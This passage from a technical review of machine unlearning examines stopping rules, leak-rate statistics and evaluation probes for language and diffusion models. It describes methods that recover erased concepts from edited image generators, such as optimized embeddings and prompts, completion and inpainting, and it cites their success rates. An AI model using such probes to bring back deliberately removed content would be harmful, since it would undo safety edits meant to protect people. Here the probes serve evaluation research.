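Rewinding guards against forgetting too little or too much, but its threshold is the held-out error of the run's last model. If unlearning has damaged that model, the threshold is too high and the rule picks a checkpoint that has forgotten too much. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) later ran a membership test on SCRUB at each epoch. On one dataset, the test's accuracy on the forget set swung sharply after epoch 13 and settled near 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On another, SCRUB failed to achieve its main unlearning goal. When the test's accuracy varies this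 much between epochs, a checkpoint with the right average error may still expose the forgotten items.

Baluta and colleagues proposed a measurement for language models that also detects errors in both directions. They compare the loss on a forgotten text with the losses on a set of reference texts:

score = average of loss on the text / (loss on the text + loss on a reference text)

A text scores 0.5 if it is as hard for the model to predict as the reference texts, and lower if it is easier. The target is the original model's score on similar texts that it never saw. Relative exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the target minus the base-2 logarithm of the current score, so a target of 0.5 and a current score of 0.25 give a relative exposure of 1. Unlearning should stop when relative exposure reaches zero, where the two scores match. A negative value means that unlearning has gone too far.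 In tests, this rule worked as well as a version that used a retrained model, but it depends on finding texts that are similar enough to the one being unlearned.

### Forget quality

For data unlearning, the most direct rule is to stop when the model matches a retrained one. On the TOFU benchmark, researchers usually measure the match with forget quality, which *TOFU* (2024) introduced and *TULIP* (2026) still uses.

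Forget quality starts from a truth ratio for each question in the forget set. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) gives the formula as

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

Each probability is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The ratio is small if the model has learned the answer and rises as unlearning removes it.

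A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. For every possible value, it computes the share of each model's ratios at or below that value. The largest difference between the two shares is the gap *D*. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

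A result above the usual bar of 0.05 means only that the test failed to detect a difference. That could be because the models are alike or because the test had too few questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation that shows how much the number of questions *n* matters:

forget quality ≈ 2 × *e*^(−*n* × *D*²)

These are the values for TOFU's three standard tasks:

| Task | Questions to forget | Forget quality at a gap of 0.15 | Largest gap that passes |
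|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.15 passes easily on the 1% task but fails on the other two. To support a claim of equality, the developer would have to name the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the true gap is smaller, allowing for sampling error.

A p-value threshold of 0.05 is also low compared with the values retrained models get. *TOFU* compared models trained without 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, using questions that neither model in a pair had trained on, and found p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. An unlearned model with a p-value of 0.06 would pass, but if it was tested on the same number of questions, it would resemble a retrained model much less than these models resemble each other.

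Forget quality can also miss differences that matter. If unlearning makes both the right and wrong answers ten times less probable, the truth ratio stays the same. The test compares whole distributions, so if one question's ratio is too high and another's is too low, the errors can cancel out. The result also depends on the reference answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* found that forget quality changed significantly between the original and reworded answers.

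Forget quality also needs a retrained model, so it is more useful for testing other stopping rules than for ending a real run.

### Substitutes for the retrained model

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, argue against a single fixed threshold because the right one varies with the model, the data and the individual item. Their method, EGUP, prompts another language model to predict how a model without the knowledge would answer. The prompt includes a few example questions, each with the true answer and the answer of a model that never learned it. In one case, about a fictitious author whose true genre was French literature, the model that had not yet learned about the author answered "alternate history", and GPT-4o predicted "science fiction".

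The loss on this guess, or proxy answer, sets the limit for the question. When the loss on the true answer rises above that limit, a penalty slows further forgetting but does not itself end the run. Liu and colleagues describe this condition in their text, but their pseudocode reverses it.

On the 5% TOFU task with Phi-1.5, a small language model, adding EGUP to NPO with a retention loss raised forget quality from 0.0878 to 0.7934 and slightly improved general ability. Both scores pass the usual threshold. By the approximation above, the gap to the retrained model fell from about 0.12 to 0.07, a real improvement but less dramatic than the change in forget quality. With Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.00008 to 0.96. But when Liu and colleagues added EGUP to gradient ascent or to NPO without a retention loss, forget quality on this task stayed near 0.00001. EGUP also changes the weight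 of each item, so the proxy answers may not account for the whole improvement.

EGUP assumes that the developer has examples of uninformed answers. These are easy to get on TOFU, where a copy of the model from before it was trained on the authors is available, but harder to get for facts from a model's original training. EGUP also assumes that a retrained model would give the true answer about as low a probability as a plausible wrong one. This assumption may fail when the true answer is easy to guess from the question.

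For image classifiers, the substitute can be unseen images of the same class. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, compare the probability the current model gives to a forgotten image's correct class with its probabilities for held-out images of that class. They express the difference as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the held-out average, and multiply the image's forgetting loss by a weight. In its simplest form,

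weight = 1 + tanh(*z*)

Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the weight lies between 0 and 2. It is 1.96 at *z* = 2, 1 at *z* = 0 and 0.04 at *z* = −2. An image that looks exactly like an average unseen one therefore still gets the full ordinary update. Forgetting nearly stops only once the image is well below that average, unless the retention loss balances it earlier.

FaLW assumes that the held-out probabilities follow a bell curve, although probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1 and often bunch near one end. It also assumes that each forgotten image is typical of its class. A retrained model would do worse than average on an unusually difficult image, but FaLW can't detect which images are difficult. It also takes the held-out average from the current model, so damage to that model shifts the target.

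In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) avoid the shifting target by using a frozen copy of the original model. For each batch of images to be forgotten, they average the frozen model's predictions on held-out images with the same mix of classes, then train the current model to predict that average for every image in the batch. This assumes that the original and retrained models behave alike on unseen images, which is more plausible when the forget set is a small random sample than when it contains most of a class.

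### Items forgotten at different speeds

Even a perfect threshold for the average can be wrong for every item. Suppose a retrained model would give two answers a probability of 0.1 each. The original model gives both 0.9, but saw the first answer rarely and the second often. In this invented example, each epoch of unlearning cuts the probability of the rare answer by half and that of the common one by a fifth:

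| Epoch | Rare answer | Common answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

No epoch is right for both answers. If the developer stops at epoch 7, when the average reaches 0.1, the common answer is nearly twice as probable as it should be and the rare one is 14 times less probable than it should be.

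In practice, the same method can over-forget one set of images and under-forget another. Yu, Zhao and colleagues removed 30% of the training images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. When the images to forget came evenly from all classes, an earlier method called SalUn scored 56.9% accuracy on them, below the retrained model's 59.1%, so it had forgotten too much. When most came from a few classes, SalUn scored 4.8%, above the retrained model's 1.8%, so it had forgotten too little. FaLW came closer to the retrained model in both cases, at 59.1% and 3.0%.

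FaLW still had large errors that the average didn't show. In another unbalanced test, its accuracy over the whole forget set was within 0.2 points of the retrained model's, but its accuracy on the classes with the fewest images to forget was 9.5 points too low. Without an adjustment that makes the weights more sensitive for those classes, it was 12.2 points too low.

Separate weights for each item let the developer stop pushing down the rare answer at epoch 3 and continue with the common one. However, both answers depend on the same network parameters. Liu and colleagues observed that the loss on forget-set items kept rising even when the updates came from other items, so the rare answer's probability may keep falling after its own push has stopped. An item weight between 0 and 2 can't raise it again, so the developer needs to keep measuring every item and may need to train some back up.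 Reporting the worst items in each direction as well as the average would at least make these errors visible.

### Damage limits

A developer can also end the run when the model's other abilities fall below a limit. Sondej and colleagues, for example, cap the retention loss for MUDMAN. For image models, it makes more sense to monitor concepts close to the erased one, which tend to degrade first.

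Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark for this called EraseBench. After erasing "cat", for example, they asked the model for tigers and cheetahs, and after erasing Van Gogh they asked for paintings in the style of Cézanne. CLIP then checked whether each image showed the requested concept. These are the recognition rates for five erasure methods applied to Stable Diffusion:

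| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |

If the damage limit were a ten-point drop on similar concepts, only UCE would pass, and it leaves the erased object recognizable in 42% of images. A damage limit can therefore end a run long before the concept is gone. If it does, the developer should record damage as the reason for stopping and not count the run as a success. Amara and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show when the damage appeared during each run or whether stopping earlier would have given a better balance between erasure and damage.

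The choice of related concepts matters as much as the damage limit. For Receler, recognition of visually similar objects fell by about 20 points. But when the erased concept was one member of a category, such as goldfish, recognition of other members, such as guppies and koi, fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. For language models, the choice of test matters in a similar way. Krishnan and colleagues found that OLMo got worse at answering questions in its own words. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests, which use only the probabilities of the given options, did not fall, so a damage limit based on those tests would never have stopped the run.

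### Limits in principle

Two theoretical results limit what any stopping rule can guarantee. Yu, He and colleagues ask whether an unlearning method that uses only gradients from the forget set can bring two models, trained on the same data in different orders, close to the same retrained model.

The proof covers gradient ascent on linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage of training keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. The models therefore start unlearning with slightly different weights. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies part of this difference. In the earlier toy model, where each step multiplied the error by 1.1, a difference of 0.01 would grow to about 3 after 60 steps. Two models within a distance *d* of the same retrained model can be at most 2*d* apart.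 After enough steps the difference exceeds 2*d*, so at least one model must be further than *d* from the retrained model.

For long runs this adds little, because gradient ascent on a squared error eventually moves away from any reference. The experiments on language models matter more, since they show models with different histories separating within a few steps, including with NPO and SimNPO, even though some pairs started with nearly identical predictions. Yu, He and colleagues didn't compare these models with retrained ones, so some may have passed close to their retrained counterparts. The results show that a rule that ignores a model's history can't guarantee this closeness for every model. They do not apply to methods that use retain-set data, prepare for unlearning during the original training or come with certificates.

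Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score calculated from a model's outputs can show that the forgotten information is gone from inside it. The original model's internal features can be added to the last hidden layer of any unlearned model with a weight of zero in the output. If the output was 2*a* and the added feature is *b*, the new output is 2*a* + 0 × *b*, which still equals 2*a*. Anyone with access to the hidden layer can read *b*, but every output test, including membership tests and comparisons with a retrained model's outputs, gives both models the same score.

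The proof assumes the model can have such extra features. It doesn't show that ordinary unlearning produces them, but a simple experiment shows the problem occurs in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a small classifier forget the handwritten digit 3 with 14 methods. Nearly all of them reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, including one that just deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the hidden layers, no approximate method matched the retrained models on every test. Some kept too much information about the digit, and others removed too much.

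Output tests can still show that a concept remains, because one clear picture of it is enough. They can also support a claim about outputs under stated conditions, which may be all a developer needs if users can't access the weights. For claims about the inside of a model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest comparing each layer with the same layer in several retrained models, though they didn't try this on language models. The method requires retraining and covers only the tests the developer chose.

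They also show that exact removal is possible if the model has a suitable design. Their models use features that were not trained on the data, followed by steps with exact formulas, so the developer can subtract an item's contribution and recompute the rest. The result matched full retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested. With features designed entirely by hand, accuracy on a standard ten-class image test was only 49%. Features from a large pretrained network raised it to 98%, but the guarantee no longer covered the data used to train that network.

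## Estimating from samples how often the concept still appears

An image classifier gives the same answer for a picture every time, so a developer needs to check that answer only once. An image generator produces a different picture for each random seed, the number that fixes its starting noise, and a chatbot usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. For these models, the developer has to estimate a rate, the share of outputs that contain the concept for a given set of prompts and settings. The estimate comes from a sample of outputs, usually checked with a detector that makes mistakes.

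The rate means little without the prompts, settings and detector used to measure it. Researchers had tested twelve erasure methods on different data with different metrics and settings, which made the results hard to compare, so Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, built a shared test program for them.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose none of *n* images contains the concept. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

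upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Images, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Some published tests use very few images per prompt. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) used five, and *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) used 30. If the concept doesn't appear in either number of images from one prompt, that is weak evidence that it is gone, although averages over many prompts are more reliable. Even an upper bound of 0.1% on how often the concept appears may be too high for a large service, since it allows up to 1,000 unwanted images in every million.

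The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but images from the same prompt are not. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested nudity removal with 100 prompts and 20 seeds for each, or 2,000 images per method. If all 2,000 images from a method were clean, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.15%. But if some prompts nearly always bring the concept back and others never do, the extra seeds add almost no information, so the sample is equivalent to about 100 independent images and the bound is 3%. To estimate an average rate on a fixed budget, a developer should therefore use more prompts rather than more seeds per prompt.

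### Correcting for the detector

A detector has a sensitivity, the share of images with the concept that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of images without the concept that it also flags. If both are known, the developer can correct the count:

estimated rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 25 of 1,000 images. Corrected for the detector's errors, the estimated share of images that show the concept is (0.025 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or about 0.6%. The 95% interval for the flagged share runs from about 1.7% to 3.7%, so the interval for the corrected share runs from zero to about 1.9%, and all 25 flags could be false alarms.

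The detector's error rates are uncertain too. A developer who found 10 false alarms in 500 clean images would estimate a rate of 2%, with an interval of about 1.0% to 3.6%. The developer could more easily have people check the 25 flagged images, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many the detector missed. The checked images should come from the edited model, because erasure can distort pictures in ways that change how the detector performs.

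CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, can detect almost any concept, but the developer has to choose the score that counts as a match. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP's text encoder, and Fuchi and Takagi avoided testing the model with the same encoder. Specialized classifiers need less tuning, but each covers only certain concepts. Wei and colleagues used separate ones for objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and logos. Their style classifier failed to find the requested style in 32.2% of the images from the unedited model, either because the model had drawn the style badly or because the classifier had missed it. An unlearning method that scored 32% "erased" on this test would therefore be no better than leaving the model unedited.

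Fuchi and Takagi counted a concept as present only if a captioning model and a separate detector both found it. If each missed 10% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would lower false alarms to 0.25% of clean images but raise misses to 19% of real cases. This makes the rule a poor choice for a developer who most wants to avoid missing the concept.

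Human raters are slower, but they can check the automatic detectors. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, five people labeled images from ten methods as nude or not. Like the detectors, they found less nudity with the paper's own method than with the comparison methods. This supports the ranking, but the developer still needs the detector's error rates to correct its count.

A detector may also find nothing because the image is ruined, as happened after gradient ascent on celebrity faces. The concept's rate should therefore always be reported with a measure of image quality.

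### Stopping at the first clean batch

Checking repeatedly during a run makes a clean result less convincing. Suppose the concept appears in 3% of images, and the developer generates 25 images after each epoch and stops at the first batch without it. A single batch is clean with probability 0.97²⁵, or 47%. If the true rate stays at 3%, the chance that the run stops within four epochs is 1 − 0.53⁴, or 92%. The final batch would then suggest that unlearning had worked, even though the concept still appeared as often as before.

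Using the same prompts and seeds at every check makes changes between epochs easier to see, but the developer then chooses the checkpoint that does best on those images, and that checkpoint may do worse on others.

The developer can use the small batches to decide when to pause, then test the chosen checkpoint on a confirmation sample with new prompts and seeds. The developer should fix the size and pass mark of this sample in advance. If the concept still appeared in 3% of the model's images, a sample of 100 independent images would miss it only about 5% of the time.

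If the model fails, the developer can resume unlearning and test again, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5% over up to five attempts, each must have a risk of no more than 1%, which requires 152 clean images per attempt instead of 100.

### Language models under repeated sampling

Repeated sampling matters for text because a user can ask the same question many times. If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing the forgotten fact, the probability that at least one of 128 independent answers reveals it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. Tests often miss this risk because they use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives only one answer per question.

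Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers and reporting an upper bound on the chance that the next one leaks. With no leaks, their bound is the formula given above for clean images, and a more general version allows for some leaks. They tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The greedy answers looked clean, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound was above 10%. With only 25 samples, even a question that never leaked would have a bound of 11%, so this result doesn't show that those questions leaked more than 10% of the time.

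For graded scores, such as the share of the reference wording that an answer reproduces, Scholten and colleagues use a looser bound that holds for every threshold at once. For 95% confidence, it adds √(ln(20)/(2*n*)) to the observed share of answers above the threshold, where *n* is the number of answers. With 1,024 answers and none above the threshold, the bound is 3.8%. A developer who chooses one threshold beforehand can record only whether each answer exceeds it and get a bound of 0.3% from the same sample. Both bounds apply only to the prompt tested.

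In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leakage grows with the number of answers. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. If every answer scores 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one leaks. They generated 200 answers per question and calculated the share of all possible groups of *k* that contain a leak. For example, if 20 of the 200 answers leak, the share of pairs that contain a leak is 1 − (180/200) × (179/199), or 19%.

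This calculation uses the sample well, but it can understate the risk of a leak on a single question. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is zero for every *k*. However, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is still 1.5% per answer, and at that rate the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is 85%.

The researchers tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the 10% task of TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so an answer can share most of its words with the true one and still get the key fact wrong. They therefore had another language model judge whether each answer implied the true one. These are the average chances of at least one leak per question:

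| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

NPO's leak rate must vary a lot between questions, which an average over single answers doesn't show. If every question leaked at the average rate of 20.6%, practically all of them would leak at least once in 128 answers, but only 74.5% do.

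Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That conclusion is too strong for data unlearning, because even the retrained model, which never saw the authors being asked about, has a 62.2% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 128, presumably by guessing. On a benchmark of news articles, they asked for the new number of Poland's bus route 666 to Hel, and the most revealing of the retrained model's 64 answers correctly gave 669. NPO exceeds the retrained model by about 4 percentage points with one answer and 12 with 128, so it under-forgets, but much less than its raw 74.5% at 128 answers suggests. BLUR-NPO and RULE leak less than the retrained model, so they over-forget if the goal is to match it. If the goal is to keep a dangerous fact from users, even a lucky guess may be too much, and RULE's low rate is an advantage.

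RULE achieves this rate by repeatedly sampling the model during unlearning and adding the leaking answers to the forget set. Scholten and colleagues had tried to reduce leaks by making the model's answers less varied. When Reisizadeh and colleagues combined that approach with NPO, the leak rates were 24.6% for one answer and 76.4% for 128, slightly higher than with NPO alone.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew as more answers were sampled, even when the temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread over the tokens, was high. With *p* = 1, it grew even at a low temperature. One improbable token is enough to start a leak, because the model then assigns high probability to the rest of the forgotten answer.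 If users can choose their own settings, the developer should test the settings that produce the most leakage.

A leak rate of zero can also come from a broken model. On open-ended questions about hazardous biology, the NPO model leaked nothing because it wrote gibberish.

### Prompts that don't name the concept

More samples from the same prompts can't reveal a failure that only other prompts trigger. Fuchi and Takagi used an earlier method called SPM to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, then prompted the model with "A painting of starry night," and it still produced a picture in his style. The prompt is close to the title of his best-known painting but doesn't name him, so a test that always included his name would have missed the failure.

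One evaluation scored 11 unlearning methods on 18 concepts. For art styles, scores were between 0.93 and 0.98 with prompts that named the style and between 0.18 and 0.58 with prompts that only hinted at it. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the score for naming prompts compares captions and the score for hinting prompts compares images. Image scores were lower even for celebrities, at 0.48 to 0.75. The method that reached 0.58 on styles also badly damaged unrelated images.

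Wei and colleagues used the same kind of score for both sorts of prompt, so their results are easier to interpret. They tested five methods on 206 concepts, using names, synonyms and descriptions written by ChatGPT. A dog, for example, became "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". They report the share of images in which the classifier didn't find the concept. Subtracting this from 100% gives the share in which it did, here for one of the stronger methods, MACE:

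| Prompt | Original model | After MACE | Share of the original rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, by name | 94.3% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Object, long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38% |
| Art style, by name | 67.8% | 3.6% | 5% |
| Art style, long description | 10.9% | 6.9% | 63% |

In the last row, erasure lowered the rate from 10.9% to 6.9%, so it removed only about a third of the cases in which a description produced a recognizable style. Such cases were rare even in the original model, and with rates this low, some of the remaining 6.9% may be false alarms. A detailed description may also give a model enough information to produce the style without having learned it under the artist's name. The results show that erasing a name leaves much of what is associated with it, but they don't show how much a model retrained without the concept would still draw.

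A developer should report how often the concept appears separately for prompts that name it and prompts that refer to it indirectly, with the original model's rate beside each. The confirmation sample should include descriptions that were not used in the unlearning. Prompts that an attacker has optimized against the model need a separate test, because a random sample of ordinary requests is unlikely to contain them.

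### Why the training loss is a poor gauge

Watching the training loss would take less compute than generating thousands of images. But the loss of a diffusion model is an average over noise levels, as the formula in Kim and Qi's survey shows. The version of ESD that Mandal and Gottwald describe likewise picks noise levels uniformly at random. The information that puts a concept into a picture isn't spread evenly over those levels.

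In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for nudity but removed the prompt partway through the 50 denoising steps. Even when they removed it after five steps, the finished picture could still show explicit nudity. Those five steps cover roughly the noisiest 100 of the 1,000 noise levels used in training. Suppose an erasure method makes the prompted prediction match the unprompted one at the other 900 levels and changes nothing at those 100. If the gap between the two predictions was originally the same at every level, the loss falls by 90%, but generation proceeds exactly as in the experiment and can still produce nudity.

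The same researchers then trained ESD on only part of the denoising process. They measured erasure as the reduction in body parts flagged by a nudity detector:

| Steps used for unlearning | Reduction in flagged body parts | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 15.4 |
| First 70%, the noisiest | 90.4% | 69.7 |
| Last 70% | 85.9% | 15.2 |

Training on the noisiest steps removed slightly more nudity but ruined the images. Zhang and colleagues advise against training on these steps because, they argue, the steps set a picture's overall layout, and the details that define a concept appear only later. This would explain the ruined images, but it is hard to reconcile with their own finding that five early steps can be enough to produce nudity.

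In *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, Park and Park (2025) give nearly the opposite advice for text prompts. They studied 45 prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce images from its training data. The difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions peaked at the noisiest levels, about 750 to 1,000, so they unlearned only there. With SISS, which ties the forgetting gradient to the retention gradient, the model then forgot more of the images, and sooner, than when SISS trained on all levels. To remove individual faces from a model that takes no prompts, they chose the middle levels, 250 to 750, where unlearning changed the forget-set gradient most.

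They also removed high spatial frequencies from the prediction error before computing the forgetting loss, because ordinary unlearning had added unwanted fine detail to reconstructions of the forgotten faces. High frequencies represent fine detail such as hair and skin texture, while the remaining low frequencies represent broad shapes. With both changes, SISS kept about the same FID on the remaining faces, and the aesthetic score of the forgotten faces' reconstructions, starting from noise level 500, rose from 4.8 to 6.1. The main comparison applies both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

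A high loss on the forgotten images can also mislead, because a developer who treats a rising loss as progress can miss over-forgetting. In one of Park and Park's membership tests, the original model's error on unseen faces was 1.3 times its error on training faces. After SISS, the error on the forgotten faces was 108 times the error on training faces. Selecting levels and frequencies reduced this to 5.8 times, still well above the ratio for unseen faces.

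The advice may conflict partly because the tasks differed, since Park and Park removed copies of particular images while Zhang and colleagues removed a broad concept. The best range of steps also differs between concepts. Zhang and colleagues began at step 25 of 50 for art styles and at step 15 for other concepts. *SPARE* (2026) switched prompts partway through generation and found that the point where two concepts diverge depends heavily on the concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that training on a few early, noisy steps was enough to remove its test concepts, even from images generated in many steps, which supports Park and Park's choice for prompts.

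No single range of noise levels represents the whole denoising process. Logging the loss separately for several ranges would show where the edited model still responds to the prompt, and it would add little computation because training already computes the errors. The developer should still count how often the concept appears in finished images generated with the guidance scales and numbers of denoising steps that users will choose.

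## Testing an image model for the concept without changing its weights

Counting finished images measures how often a concept appears for a given set of prompts. If an edited model never draws a dog, the images alone don't show whether it has lost the ability to draw one or whether the word "dog" just no longer produces one. As Lu and colleagues point out, a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk".

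Probes can help tell these cases apart. The tester keeps the edited model's weights fixed and changes its inputs, such as the prompt, a partly finished picture or the noise. However, many probes give the model information about the concept, so when the concept appears, part of it may have come from the probe.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit can suppress a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides image generation, so the concept's name produces something else. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the probability that the model draws the concept without any prompt, called the concept's "unconditional likelihood" in the published version of their study.

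Bayes' rule shows why the difference matters:

P(picture | prompt) = P(picture) × P(prompt | picture) / P(prompt)

Suppose 0.1% of the pictures a model draws without a prompt look like Van Gogh's. Avoidance breaks the link between his name and these pictures but leaves the 0.1% in place, so another input may still produce them. If destruction reduces the 0.1% to zero, no prompt will produce them, provided the model's prompted and unprompted predictions agree. Nothing forces them to agree exactly in a real network, so it is best to treat the two mechanisms as extremes. Lu and colleagues found methods that behaved like avoidance under some probes and like destruction under others.

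### The probes and their results

Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE calculates its edit with an exact formula, and RECE repeats this kind of edit for inputs that still bring the concept back. ESD-x trains only the layers that connect the prompt to the image, while ESD-u trains other layers. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. The seventh method is gradient ascent.

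They used these probes:

- Optimized inputs: Textual Inversion adjusts an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word, until the edited model produces pictures like a set of examples. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt that brings the concept back.
- Completion: the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model does the rest.
- Inpainting: the edited model fills in a blank box in the middle of a picture of the concept.
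- Added noise: the software adds extra random noise after each denoising step, which lets the picture drift away from its usual path.

These are the shares of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the share of correct images for the other 12 concepts, which the edit was supposed to leave alone:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimized embedding | Optimized prompt | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
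|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
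| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when tested with ordinary prompts, but with an optimized embedding, the UCE models drew the concept in 71.2% of images, not far below the 78.0% that the original model reached with ordinary prompts. The gradient ascent models drew it in only 0.6% of images with an optimized embedding. But the three methods that best resisted the optimized embedding, including gradient ascent, damaged other concepts the most.

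Gradient ascent's models still drew about half of the other concepts correctly, so general damage doesn't fully explain its low scores. The scores also depend on when the researchers stopped. They ran 60 steps for most concepts but only 10 for garbage trucks and English springer spaniels, and chose cautious settings to limit the damage. Longer or shorter runs might have changed gradient ascent's place in the table.

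A single probe can miss a concept that the model can still generate. RECE held the concept to 7.2% against optimized prompts, a lower rate than Task Vector, but the optimized embedding brought it back in 58.2% of images.

### Completing a picture

The completion probe comes from an earlier critique, *Unlearning or Concealment?*, in which Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) argue that common methods separate a concept from its prompts but leave it in the model. They call this concealment. In one example, the original model ran the first quarter of the denoising steps for "Starry Night by Van Gogh", and a model edited with ESD-x to forget Van Gogh's style finished the painting. In another, a model edited with a different method to erase the illustrator Greg Rutkowski's style finished a dragon in that style. The probe doesn't always recover the erased concept, though. Nudity did not return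 in a model edited with SDD, which trains the prompted prediction to match the unprompted one.

Completion works well against UCE and ESD-x probably because both methods change only how the prompt affects the picture. Once the rough shape of a church has emerged from the noise, the model can fill in the rest using its unprompted prediction, which the edit leaves mostly intact. This would also explain the earlier finding that the original Stable Diffusion could still draw nudity when the prompt was removed after five steps.

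That finding also makes the probe weaker evidence of what remains after unlearning. If five steps can determine what a picture will show, the original model may have largely determined the result by running them. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran ten steps instead of five, so a developer who reports a completion rate should also give the number of steps and, ideally, the rates for several step counts.

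### Why every method fails the inpainting test

The classifier recognized the concept in 77.7% of the pictures the original model inpainted. After erasure, the rate was still between 61.7% (gradient ascent) and 69.1% (UCE and ESD-x). Taken at face value, these figures suggest that no method removed much of the concept.

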